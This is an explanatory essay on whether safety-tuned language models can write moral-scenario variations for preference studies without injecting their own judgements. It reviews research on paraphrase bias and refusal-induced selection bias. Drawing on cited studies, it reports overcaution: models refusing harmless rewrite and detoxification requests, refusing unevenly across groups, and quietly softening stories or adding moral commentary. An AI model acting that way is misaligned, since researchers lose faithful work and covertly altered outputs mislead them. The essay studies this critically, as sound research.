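# Can a safety-tuned language model write prompt variations without adding its own moral judgements?

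## How language models are used to vary prompts in studies of preferences

Researchers who study moral preferences often describe one situation in several versions, collect a judgement on each and compare the results. The judgements may come from people or from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue any text it is given. In many recent studies, a language model also writes the versions. The models in common use are further trained to avoid content their developers regard as harmful, and through this training their output also comes to reflect views about what is acceptable. Can such a model write the versions a study needs without adding moral judgements of its own?

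Take a nurse who tells a patient that his insurance will pay for a treatment in full. She knows that he will owe a large part of the bill. She lies because she expects him to refuse the treatment otherwise, and she believes that he needs it. A researcher who wants to know what moves people's verdict on her could ask for three altered versions of the story:

- New wording: "Although she knew that the patient would have to find much of the money himself, the nurse assured him that his insurance would cover everything. She thought he would turn the treatment down if he knew, and that his health would suffer."
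- A new motive: the nurse tells the same lie, but she tells it because she earns a commission on the treatment.
- Silence instead of a lie: the nurse never mentions the cost. The patient assumes that his insurance will pay, and for the sake of his health she lets him think so.

Each of these is a *perturbation*, a deliberately altered version of a prompt or scenario that shows whether a judgement changes with it.

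### Invariance tests and directional tests

The reworded story supports an *invariance test*. The events are the same, so the judgement should not change, and if it does, the wording caused the change. For the commission and the silence, the researcher uses a *directional test*, deliberately changing one morally relevant feature and measuring how far and in which direction the judgement moves.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted two tests from software engineering to check programs that classify text. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change whether the program rates the tweet as positive or negative, but Google's commercial system changed its answer in 20.8% of such swaps. Adding an insult should never make the rating more positive, and the same system failed that test 34.6% of the time. Researchers don't need to know the correct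 answers to use either test, only how two answers should relate. This makes the tests suitable for ethics, where people dispute the answers.

Ribeiro and colleagues fixed the expected direction in advance, but researchers studying preferences often cannot. Some people will regard the nurse's silence as nearly as bad as her lie and others will not, and the researcher wants to measure that difference. Deciding which of the two tests a perturbation belongs in also requires a moral judgement. Most cases are harder to sort than the two in UAB Reporter's (2026) account of work by the philosopher Joshua May with researchers at Google DeepMind: a lie to a spouse is usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and telling it on a Monday rather than a Tuesday makes no difference.

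Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran both tests in one design. They had nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, make a decision in three workplace scenarios. Each scenario had five paraphrases at each of five levels of stakes, and they sampled every combination 100 times. In one scenario, a support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and the extra cost ranges from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan in 96% of runs at the lowest extra cost and 2% at the highest.

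To check whether such a response is orderly, Libert and colleagues divided the net movement between the lowest and highest stakes by the total movement over all the steps, with an allowance for sampling noise. Rates of 10, 30, 20, 50 and 60% would score about 0.71 before that allowance, because the drop from 30 to 20% makes the total movement 70 points and the net movement only 50. Only five of the 27 pairs of model and scenario scored below 0.9. But for eight of the nine models, the rate differed by more than 50 percentage points between paraphrases at some level of stakes, and the largest difference was 99 points.

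These figures cover only three scenarios, so they illustrate a method more than they rank models. A shift of 99 points counts against the model only if all five texts pose the same moral question. If one paraphrase had described the customer as slightly more confused, some of the shift would have been a reasonable response to a different case.

### From instruction to estimate

The *generator* is the language model that writes the perturbations. The *subject* is the model or the people whose preferences the study examines. The *labeller*, also a model or a person, assigns a judgement or category to each text, for instance by deciding whether a free-form answer blames the nurse. One model can have several of these roles in the same study.

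Researchers give the generator an instruction that names a *target attribute*, the one feature that the perturbation should change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to measure what scoring models respond to, gives a typical example: "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." For the nurse, the target attribute might be her motive. Anything else that the generator alters is an *off-target change*. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when it rewrote a text, whatever the instruction. Rewrites can also differ from the original in tone and length.

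Changing a few words can alter a moral judgement, though correcting a typo rarely will. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports experiments in which people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones. Rewordings of this kind hardly affected the ratings of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Those models are old, but a model that misses such a difference when rating a text may well miss it when writing or checking one.

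In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draw up 52 moral themes from a dictionary of more than 3,000 words scored for moral content. GPT-5.4 then generated 4,532 short stories on those themes. An automatic filter based on the dictionary rejected 318 of them (7.0%), and the researchers selected 1,000 from the rest. GPT-5.4 varied these by adding morally irrelevant details, and in a further round it added details that would matter morally in a different story but not in the one being varied. Two experts read a sample of the results, and after 30 stories they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

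The filter on the first round of additions accepted a rewritten story only if its ratio of moral to non-moral content, as scored by the dictionary, had fallen. Adding non-moral text lowers that ratio, but so does replacing a word like "lied" with something milder. The filter could therefore accept a rewrite that toned down the conduct, and only the experts' reading of a sample could have caught it.

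Kilov and colleagues asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each story, three times per version. The eight included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.4 analysed stories it had written. By contrast, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the generator for its balance of capability and cost, and did not use it as a judge.

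For the labelling step, Kilov and colleagues used a fixed calculation of how close in meaning two answers are. They did not ask a model to judge the answers because they reasoned that it could do so reliably only if it already had the moral sensitivity being tested. Answers to the original and perturbed stories had average similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for answers to unrelated stories. But the number of features on the lists changed in most conditions, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral shift behind those changes.

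The last step is the estimate. If $J$ is the subject's rating, $y_i$ an original story and $\tilde{y}_i$ its perturbed version, the simplest estimate of the effect over $n$ stories is the average difference:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\tilde{y}_i) - J(y_i)\right]$$

Suppose people rate the nurse's conduct 3.8 on a seven-point scale of wrongness when she acts for the patient's health, and 5.6 when she acts for her commission. The estimated effect of the motive is 1.8 points. If the generator also made her feel guilty in the commission version, the 1.8 points combine the effects of the motive and the guilt. Recruiting more respondents would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

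### Why a model does the writing

People wrote perturbations by hand for decades. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that this takes considerable creativity and effort, and often produces tests that cover little or are expensive. They used templates instead, which are sentences with slots that a program fills from lists of words. A template can change Monday to Tuesday in a thousand stories, but it can't make the nurse stay silent instead of lying, because the patient's reply and the nurse's reasons must also change for the story to stay coherent. A language model can make all those changes from a one-sentence instruction, and the result usually reads like ordinary prose.

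A language model can also write variations in very large numbers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and analysed the responses of twelve models. Few research budgets would cover paying people to write that many scenarios. People hired online may also use language models to do the writing. Kilov and colleagues cite a study in which answers written with a language model's help made up as much as 45% of survey submissions.

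### What safety tuning does

A language model first learns to predict text, in a long phase called pretraining. After this phase, it will continue a cruel or dangerous passage about as readily as a harmless one. *Safety tuning* is later training that teaches the model to avoid content its developer considers harmful. In a common procedure, people compare pairs of responses, or another model compares them against written principles. A reward model learns to predict which response would be preferred, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Libert and colleagues describe refusing dangerous requests and complying with policy as primary objectives of this training.

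*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the written principles used to train models often contain contradictions and gaps, which leaves annotators and training algorithms considerable discretion in deciding between conflicting principles. A model can therefore acquire a moral leaning that isn't stated in any document.

Safety tuning remains in effect when a researcher supplies the story and asks only for a rewrite, because the same trained network produces both rewrites and refusals. For the commission version, the generator has to describe a nurse who deceives a sick man for money, in the same flat tone as the original. That description superficially resembles text that safety tuning makes less likely. How often this resemblance causes problems has to be measured for each model.

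### Three separate failures

The generator may refuse to write the commission version, which leaves a gap in the study. If refusals are more common for the worst conduct, the study's estimates will cover a milder range of behaviour than the researcher planned.

The generator may instead write the text but alter it, for example by making the nurse hesitate before she speaks or by adding a closing sentence about the patient's right to honest information. The data then has no missing entries, but the subjects judge a different story from the one the researcher requested.

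Even when the prompt variations are faithful to the original, the scores may be wrong because the model labelling the answers skews them. For example, a respondent might write that he can see why the nurse did it but would not have done it himself, and the model might label this as condemnation.

A generator that does well on one of these criteria may still do badly on the others. For example, it may avoid refusals entirely by making the nurse more sympathetic, which is worse for the study than an open refusal because nobody notices it.

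### Bias that any editor would bring

Some unwanted changes have causes other than safety tuning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had revised their drafts using an expert's comments, and the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' did, and in a shared direction, while the students' small changes varied in direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns, while the students' changes were typically under 5% for any class of word. In one edit meant to correct only grammar, Claude Haiku changed the claim that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the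 drawbacks into the claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

Language models have also edited more heavily than people in tasks with no moral content. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52.2% of segments in draft translations, while models from the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families changed 87 to 99%. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), models edited scientific abstracts more widely than people did, even when the prompt specified how much text to change.

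These comparisons provide a baseline, though a slightly unfair one for the essays, because the students knew what they had meant to say and an outside editor would not. They compare tuned models with people, never with the same models before tuning, so they cannot show how much of the excess comes from safety tuning. To attribute a change to safety tuning, a researcher needs to compare the same model before and after tuning, and to include stories in which nothing morally doubtful happens. If a model lengthens every story by a third, including one in which the nurse only books an appointment, the extra length is a general tendency of the model. Safety tuning is the more likely source if the nurse's guilt appears only in the commission version and only after tuning.

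## Which changes leave the moral question the same

An *allowable change* is one that a study treats as leaving the moral question the same, as every invariance test requires. A short argument suggests that a language model can't write these changes without making moral judgements, whatever its training:

1. To write a version that preserves the moral question, the writer has to decide which features of the story are morally irrelevant.
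2. Deciding which features are morally irrelevant is a moral judgement.
3. The instruction rarely makes this decision for the writer.
4. So when a language model does the writing, its own judgement fills the gap.

For this conclusion, the model counts as making a judgement if it keeps some features of a story and changes others, and a writer with different moral views would have chosen differently. The model doesn't need to hold moral beliefs.

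### Every rewrite changes something

Most philosophers accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one nurse acted wrongly and another did not, something else must differ between them, such as what they said or why they said it. This principle, *moral supervenience*, implies that an exact copy of a nurse's story poses the same moral question as the original. But a perturbation always changes something, and supervenience doesn't determine which differences matter morally. It is consistent with a theory on which only the patient's health matters, and with one on which the day of the week when the nurse lied matters.

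Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, writes $x \equiv y$ when two possible worlds $x$ and $y$ "differ only in ways that are evaluatively irrelevant". Brown is interested in how the values of parts add up and can leave open which differences are irrelevant, but a researcher who wants perturbations has to decide. Although $x \equiv y$ and $y \equiv z$ together imply $x \equiv z$, a series of changes that each seem harmless can still change the moral question. Cutting the patient's share of the bill from 20,000 dollars to 19,900 hardly alters the nurse's case. After 200 such cuts he owes nothing, and she is telling the truth. Anyone who has a model vary its own variations therefore needs to compare each one with the original story.

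A researcher can avoid the moral decision by asking only for strict paraphrase if the changes are limited to spelling and layout. When the new text states exactly the same facts, supervenience guarantees the same moral status, and comparing facts takes no moral theory. But this restriction rules out even swapping Monday for Tuesday, which changes a fact, and ordinary paraphrases are rarely so exact. The first rewording of the nurse's story looked faithful, but it dropped the word "lies" and said that she "assured" the patient instead.

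### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call words such as "kind", "tactful", "selfish" and "cruel" *thick*. According to Väyrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying these words involves both evaluating something and giving a substantial non-evaluative description of it. Someone who calls a man cruel to his brother conveys roughly what he did and condemns it. "Good" and "wrong" are *thin* because they evaluate but describe very little.

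A generator rewording this sentence can keep "cruel", but then it has changed little. It can write "harsh", which is milder. It can also write that he laughed when his brother cried, which removes the explicit condemnation but adds an event that isn't in the original.

Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation in a thick word is part of its meaning or comes only from how people use it. If it is part of the meaning, replacing "cruel" with a neutral description changes the content, and a careful check of meaning should catch the change. If it comes only from use, the replacement can pass that check while readers still judge the two texts differently. "Lie" is a less clear case than "cruel", but many readers will hear disapproval in it that "assured him" lacks, even though they can work out from either version that the nurse deceived her patient.

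### The lie and the silence

Suppose a researcher wants an allowable change to the nurse's story, and the generator has her keep quiet about the cost instead of lying. The patient still accepts the treatment, recovers and owes the same bill. The two versions may well be equivalent under a theory that counts only outcomes, but they differ under one that forbids lying and sometimes permits silence. Two writers with these views could agree on every fact in both stories and still disagree about whether the change is allowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* likewise rejects as implausible the idea that moral reasoning is only a matter of getting the non-moral facts right.

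Naming a theory does not always settle the matter either. Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998) stresses that an act's results include its side effects and long-term consequences. If the patient later finds out, he might forgive a silence but never trust a nurse again after a lie, so even someone who counts only outcomes would have to treat the two versions differently. *Deontology*, which defends the view that outcomes alone do not determine what is right, points out that the outcome being judged may include the act itself. Someone who judges by outcomes and considers the lie itself bad could then distinguish the two versions even if everything afterwards were the same.

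One could object that many judgements of irrelevance are too easy to call moral. For example, no serious moral theory gives weight to the colour of the nurse's curtains. The objection is fair, and it limits how much the argument shows. A generator that changes only the curtains makes a moral judgement, but nobody would dispute it, and it doesn't harm the study. Problems arise only with features whose relevance is disputed or varies from story to story.

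### How context changes a feature's weight

A fixed list of harmless details would solve much of the problem if a detail that is irrelevant in one story were irrelevant in all of them. In *The Additive Fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticized a common style of argument that relies on a similar assumption. Brown illustrates it with the philosopher James Rachels's two cases of a man who sets out to drown his cousin. In one case he drowns him, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and does nothing. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in itself, in euthanasia or anywhere else. Kagan objected that this argument depends on an unstated assumption that each feature adds a fixed amount to the moral total, whatever else is true of the case.

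The same feature can even improve one situation and worsen another. On a view that Brown takes from Kant, happiness makes a situation better if the happy person is virtuous, but worse if that person is vicious. On that view, the question of whether happiness makes a situation better has no answer unless we specify whose happiness it is.

In the nurse's case, imagine that people rate the wrongness of four versions on the seven-point scale:

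| Her motive | She lies | She stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's health | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Her commission | 5.6 | 5.6 |

These invented figures would make sense if people thought that profiting from a patient's ignorance is as bad as lying to him. A researcher who tested the swap from lying to silence only on the commission story would find no difference and might list it as allowable, but in the health story the same swap makes a difference of 0.9 points. Whether an ordinary detail matters also depends on the story. The weather is irrelevant to the nurse's lie, but it matters a great deal when we judge someone who leaves a dog in a parked car.

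Some philosophers defend the additive picture. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, argues that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features. Brown's defence is more technical. Let $v$ be value, and let $X \cap Y$ be the proposition that $X$ and $Y$ are both true. The naive rule is

$$v(X \cap Y) = v(X) + v(Y).$$

If $Y$ is the same proposition as $X$, this gives $v(X) = 2v(X)$, so everything has a value of zero. The mistake lies in counting the overlap between $X$ and $Y$ twice. Brown therefore replaces $v(Y)$ with the value of the part of the conjunction that does not overlap with $X$, namely the proposition that either $X$ is false or $Y$ is true:

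$$v(X \cap Y) = v(X) + v(\bar{X} \cup Y).$$

The corrected rule is compatible with the Kantian view, and Brown shows that it puts almost no constraint on the values of complete situations. This keeps additivity defensible but doesn't help the researcher, because the subjects rate complete stories. Even someone who believes that value is additive can accept all four figures in the table, for instance by treating "profiting from a patient's ignorance" as a separate feature. The generator would then have to detect that combination wherever it occurred.

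### Letting people decide

A researcher could define "the same question" by agreement, without settling moral theory. They would show people the original and altered stories, ask whether the difference ought to affect the verdict, and allow the change if nearly everyone says no. Kilov and colleagues did something close to this when two experts checked their added details. The method replaces a model's unstated judgement with a procedure that other researchers can repeat.

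But someone must choose which people to ask. Nurses may regard silence about costs as a routine part of the job, while patients who have received such a bill may not. Someone must also choose whether to ask what changes people's verdicts or what they think should change them, since the answers can differ. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, selected their perturbations by what changes verdicts. They had GPT-4o vary dilemmas about breaking a moral rule in three ways that psychologists have found to shift judgements: stating the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, and replacing strangers with people close to the person deciding. They count all three as morally relevant. But someone whose verdict changed on reading about "terrified screams" might well say on reflection that the screams were no reason to decide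 differently, since the suffering was just as bad in the plainer version.

Sauter and Schirmer also put 20 of the scenarios to 132 people. Closeness to the victims shifted their choices towards breaking the rule the most, by an average of 12.2 percentage points, followed by vivid suffering (10.5 points) and stated benefits (8.3 points). The order was reversed in the average across 22 models. The survey was small and its three figures are close together, so the human ranking could change with more respondents. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a model's judgement of which changes matter can replace people's.

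Researchers have to choose a panel, but the purpose of the study often determines which one. A hospital that wants to know what its patients think about disclosure should ask its patients which changes matter. Even then, relying on the panel's agreement causes two problems. First, if 95% agreement is enough, a change can be accepted even though one patient in twenty thinks it alters the moral question, and a study of minority moral views shouldn't ignore their views. Second, if the researcher wants to know whether patients distinguish lying from staying silent, the panel will have answered that question before the study begins.

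### What instructions leave to the generator

The study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva shows how the decision reaches a generator in practice. They took 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven altered versions of each, in three families:

- *Surface edits* remove a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one.
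- *Changes of point of view* retell the post in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang.
- *Persuasion cues* add a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

For the trivial change, Gemini had instructions to alter exactly one "morally irrelevant detail", with examples that included changing sunny weather to rainy. It also had to leave alone relationships, intentions, outcomes and anything else that could affect moral judgement. Gemini therefore has to decide for each post what could affect moral judgement. Even the weather is morally relevant if the post is about a dog in a parked car, because sun can make the car dangerously hot.

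Gemini had to choose a "non-essential" background sentence to remove. In a post about body image, it deleted the sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models in the study then changed their verdict. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether weight is background in a dispute about body image. The instructions for changing the point of view required activities, settings and relationships to stay the same but did not mention intentions or outcomes. For the third-person version, they also called for neutral language.

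One study can't prove that instructions rarely settle which changes leave the moral question the same, but the usual alternatives leave similar gaps. Reber and colleagues' wording, "change nothing else", gives no guidance when a story needs several changes to stay coherent. A written specification can settle more cases in advance, but only those its writer thought of.

### How often the verdicts changed

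Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the posts to four subject models and collected 129,156 judgements on the altered versions. The possible judgements were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that more information was needed. The researchers counted a judgement as flipped if it differed from the model's most common answer in three runs on the original post. Their baseline for noise was the share of original posts on which the three runs disagreed.

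| Subject model | Noise baseline | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

The researchers regard the surface flips as mostly noise. This is doubtful for GPT-4.1, because surface edits flip its verdicts at nearly twice its baseline rate. The baseline is also high, since three runs have more chances to disagree than one new answer has to differ from the majority. So some surface edits probably affected verdicts. Changing the point of view flips verdicts at far above the baseline rate in every model, and in 37.9% of the dilemmas the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

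Two reviewers checked 100 of the roughly 32,000 altered texts. Both judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and the paper reports that 94% passed every check. However, one reviewer marked 19 texts as containing unintended changes and the other marked 8, and they agreed on only 75 of the 100. These figures imply that 26 texts were flagged by at least one reviewer and only one by both, so at least 20 of the texts that passed had been flagged. The researchers describe the disagreements as minor, such as shifts of tone or awkwardly placed sentences. A shift of tone may be minor to a reader who only checks the events, but it can matter a good deal to one who has to assign blame. The reviewers were also making a moral judgement when they decided that the core conflict survived.

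### Two readings of the 24.3%, and a third

The researchers interpret the models' judgements as unstable, because only the telling of each conflict changed. Their reading is supported by another result. When they moved the evaluation instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate field for standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed. The stories were the same, so these models can certainly change their verdicts for no good reason. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because the 22.5% comes from 100 posts chosen to represent four verdicts equally. In the full collection, more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts rarely changed.

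The change from first to third person may also not have been morally neutral. A first-person post is testimony from someone with an interest in the verdict, and a sensible reader allows for what the narrator may have left out. A neutral third-person account presents the same claims as established facts, so a reader who changes their verdict may be weighing the evidence properly. The models seem to treat the narrator as a witness, since they blamed the narrator 1.9 percentage points more often when the narrator added a claim to have done nothing wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly alter who seems responsible, how clear the intentions are and how close the people seem, and that these can matter morally.

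The paper's example of a third-person rewrite shows how this can happen. In the original, the narrator says that their ex gave them an old gaming chair because they needed one, and that the couple broke up. In the rewrite, a "partner" gives the chair and says to keep it, with no mention of the need or the break-up. The paper may have shortened both passages. If it didn't, Gemini removed facts that bear on who should have the chair. At least three of the four models changed their verdict on this post.

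A third possible explanation is that the evaluation templates used different wording. The models judged the original posts using the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole" and "Everyone Sucks Here". For the retold versions, the labels referred to fault instead, and the first-person version also ended with the question "Am I at fault?". Someone can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an asshole, so some flips may be correct answers to a different question.

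The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person versions barely changed the narrator's perspective, yet 21.3% of verdicts flipped. The rate for third-person versions was only six points higher, at 27.3%. Much of the 24.3% average may therefore come from the labels, the missing slang or Gemini's incidental rewording, and comparatively little from the change of perspective that the researchers emphasise.

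Researchers could separate the effect of the new labels from the effect of the rewriting by judging each original post with the new labels and each retold post with the old ones. For the verdicts that still flipped, someone would have to decide whether a first-person account poses the same moral question as a neutral report of the same events.

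## Variations the model refuses to write

Refusals can bias an estimate as well as leave gaps in the data. Suppose a researcher has a thousand stories in which someone lies for another person's good, as the nurse does, and asks a model to give each liar a selfish motive instead. If the model refuses some requests at random, the researcher has fewer stories. But if it refuses mainly where the selfish motive would have changed people's judgement most, the average over the remaining stories will understate how much motives matter.

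### How refusals bias an average

Let $D$ be the effect for one story, meaning the judgement on the perturbed version minus the judgement on the original. Let $C = 1$ if the generator writes the perturbed version and $C = 0$ if it refuses. For a refused version, $D$ is the effect the researcher would have measured if someone had written it. The researcher wants the average over all stories, $E[D]$, but the written versions give only

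$$E[D \mid C=1] = \frac{E[DC]}{P(C=1)}.$$

By the definition of covariance, $E[DC] = E[D]\,P(C=1) + \mathrm{Cov}(D,C)$. Substituting this and subtracting $E[D]$ gives the bias:

$$E[D \mid C=1] - E[D] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

The covariance is zero if refusals are unrelated to effect size, and negative if the generator tends to refuse the stories with the largest effects.

Here is an invented example, with effects on a scale from 0 to 1:

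| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the set | 80% | 20% |
| Effect | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Refused | 2% | 40% |
| Written, as a share of the whole set | 78.4% | 12% |

The true mean is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$. The written versions make up 90.4% of the set, and their mean is $(0.784 \times 0.1 + 0.12 \times 0.5)/0.904 \approx 0.153$. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance of about −0.024 divided by 0.904 is −0.027. The study underestimates the effect by 15%, although the generator refused only 9.6% of requests. If it had refused 9.6% of each kind of case, the estimate would have been correct. Readers therefore need more than the overall refusal rate to judge how far to trust the result.

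### Bounds and reweighting

A researcher can calculate how wrong the estimate could be without knowing anything about the refused versions. If every effect lies between 0 and 1, setting all the missing effects to 0 gives the lowest possible mean, 0.138, and setting them all to 1 gives the highest, 0.234. The true mean must lie between these two figures, sampling error aside. The lower bound depends on the assumption that a selfish motive never makes anyone judge a lie more leniently. If effects could be as low as −1, the lower bound would drop to 0.042. The distance between the bounds is the refused share multiplied by the range of possible effects, so at high refusal rates the bounds exclude few possible values.

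Reweighting gives a single figure but requires a stronger assumption. The researcher sorts the stories by severity beforehand, finds the share of each group that the generator wrote, and weights each written version by the inverse of that share. Each written severe version counts $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ times and each mild one $1/0.98 \approx 1.02$ times, which brings the mean back to 0.18. This works if the refused versions in each group would have had the same average effect as the written ones. If the refused severe versions would have had an average effect of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the true mean would be 0.196, but reweighting would still give 0.18.

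Reweighting fails for a kind of case that the generator always refuses, because there are no written versions to count more heavily. Giving the mild cases more weight instead would assume that severe cases have the same effect, which is false in the example. The researcher could keep the mild estimate and put bounds on the effect in severe cases, but the resulting range, 0.08 to 0.28, is wide. The other options are to restrict the study's conclusions to mild cases, or to have a person or a less heavily tuned model write the severe ones.

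Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, applied similar weighting to refusal rates. Some social groups appear more often in toxic prompts, which models refuse more often anyway. The researchers therefore calculated each group's refusal rate separately for benign and toxic prompts, then averaged the two using the same weights for every group. This changed the rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken.

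Equalising the number of texts per group is a cruder correction. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eight models to generate training data for hate speech detectors. They removed the refusals and selected 67,000 of the 791,000 labelled texts, balanced across identity groups. Balancing compensates when a model refuses to write about one group more often than another. But if the model wrote a kind of statement about one group and always refused to write it about another, balancing can't supply the missing texts.

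### Which requests models refuse

Refusals are rare in some writing tasks. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) asked models to write replies that counter hate speech. Only one model refused any of the inputs, and it refused at most 0.9% of them. Refusals can be much more common in other tasks, even harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas gave 21 open-weight models harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%.

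In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) studied a task closer to writing perturbations. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, to "detoxify" hateful or offensive posts from three English datasets while preserving their meaning. Refusing has little obvious benefit for safety, because the request is for a less harmful text, but refusal rates still ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one dataset to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. These rates include partial refusals, in which the model did the task but added moral comment.

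To see whose posts went missing, Im and colleagues calculated a *bias ratio* for each category of target $c$:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of category } c \text{ among the refusals}}{\text{share of category } c \text{ in the original data}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the category is overrepresented among the refusals. The averages over all nine models and three datasets include these:

| Target of the post | Bias ratio |
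|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

The ratio also equals the refusal rate in a category divided by the overall rate, if a post with several targets counts once for each. A researcher comparing reactions to insults about nationality and gender would therefore lose the nationality texts at about twice the rate as the gender texts. Posts about sexual orientation had a ratio of 1.43 for GPT-4o mini but 0.70 for Mixtral, so weights calculated for one generator may be wrong for another.

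For most of the models, the refused posts were also more toxic than the dataset average, according to a separate program's scores. This resembles the invented example, in which the generator mostly refuses severe cases. The resemblance doesn't prove that the refused posts would have had larger effects in a study of preferences, because Im and colleagues did not collect anyone's judgements of the rewrites.

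Another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, labelled both the refusals and the target groups. Its refusal labels matched the consensus of two human annotators on 87% of 200 outputs, but this check did not cover the target groups. Phi-4 had flagged half of these outputs as refusals, a far higher proportion than in the full data. If the 26 disagreements were evenly split between flagged and unflagged outputs, a reported refusal rate of 10% would correspond to about 20% by the annotators' standard. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the finding that refusals are uneven.

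Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found similar unevenness when they held the wording fixed. They inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 templates requesting harmful text and gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. All three models refused requests about Mexicans more often than requests about most other nationalities, and refused requests about Americans, Canadians and the French least often. Uneven refusal is a particular problem for matched pairs, because a pair is lost if the generator refuses either half.

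### Refusals by newer models

Relationships between people can influence refusals even more than group labels do. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, tested whether six systems would write short first-person justifications of digital abuse, such as tracking someone or sharing intimate images. The 1,600 prompts varied the relationship, the conduct, the history of consent and how strongly the victim resisted. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%, while the other four systems, including Gemini 3 Flash, each refused less than 1%.

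The few texts Claude wrote were mostly about milder cases. It wrote 29 of 400 when the victim showed only implicit discomfort, but 1 of 400 when she had taken defensive action such as blocking the man. Lyu and colleagues then made 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called the victim an intimate partner or someone the man hardly knew. ChatGPT wrote 4.4 times as many texts about partners, and Claude 10.8 times as many. The pairs came mainly from conditions where a model had already written something, so these ratios may not hold for all prompts. The researchers believe the systems should refuse all these requests. A developer may well agree, but a study of how people judge such justifications would still lack the refused texts.

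Some newer models refuse less than their predecessors, and others refuse more. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave far fewer stock refusals to harmful prompts than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but a newer Qwen model gave more than its predecessor. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, found that Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of items and its successor Opus 5.5 refused 41%. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), however, Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 requests to choose between a gamble and a sure amount, while Opus 5.5 refused so many that the researchers excluded it from their analysis.

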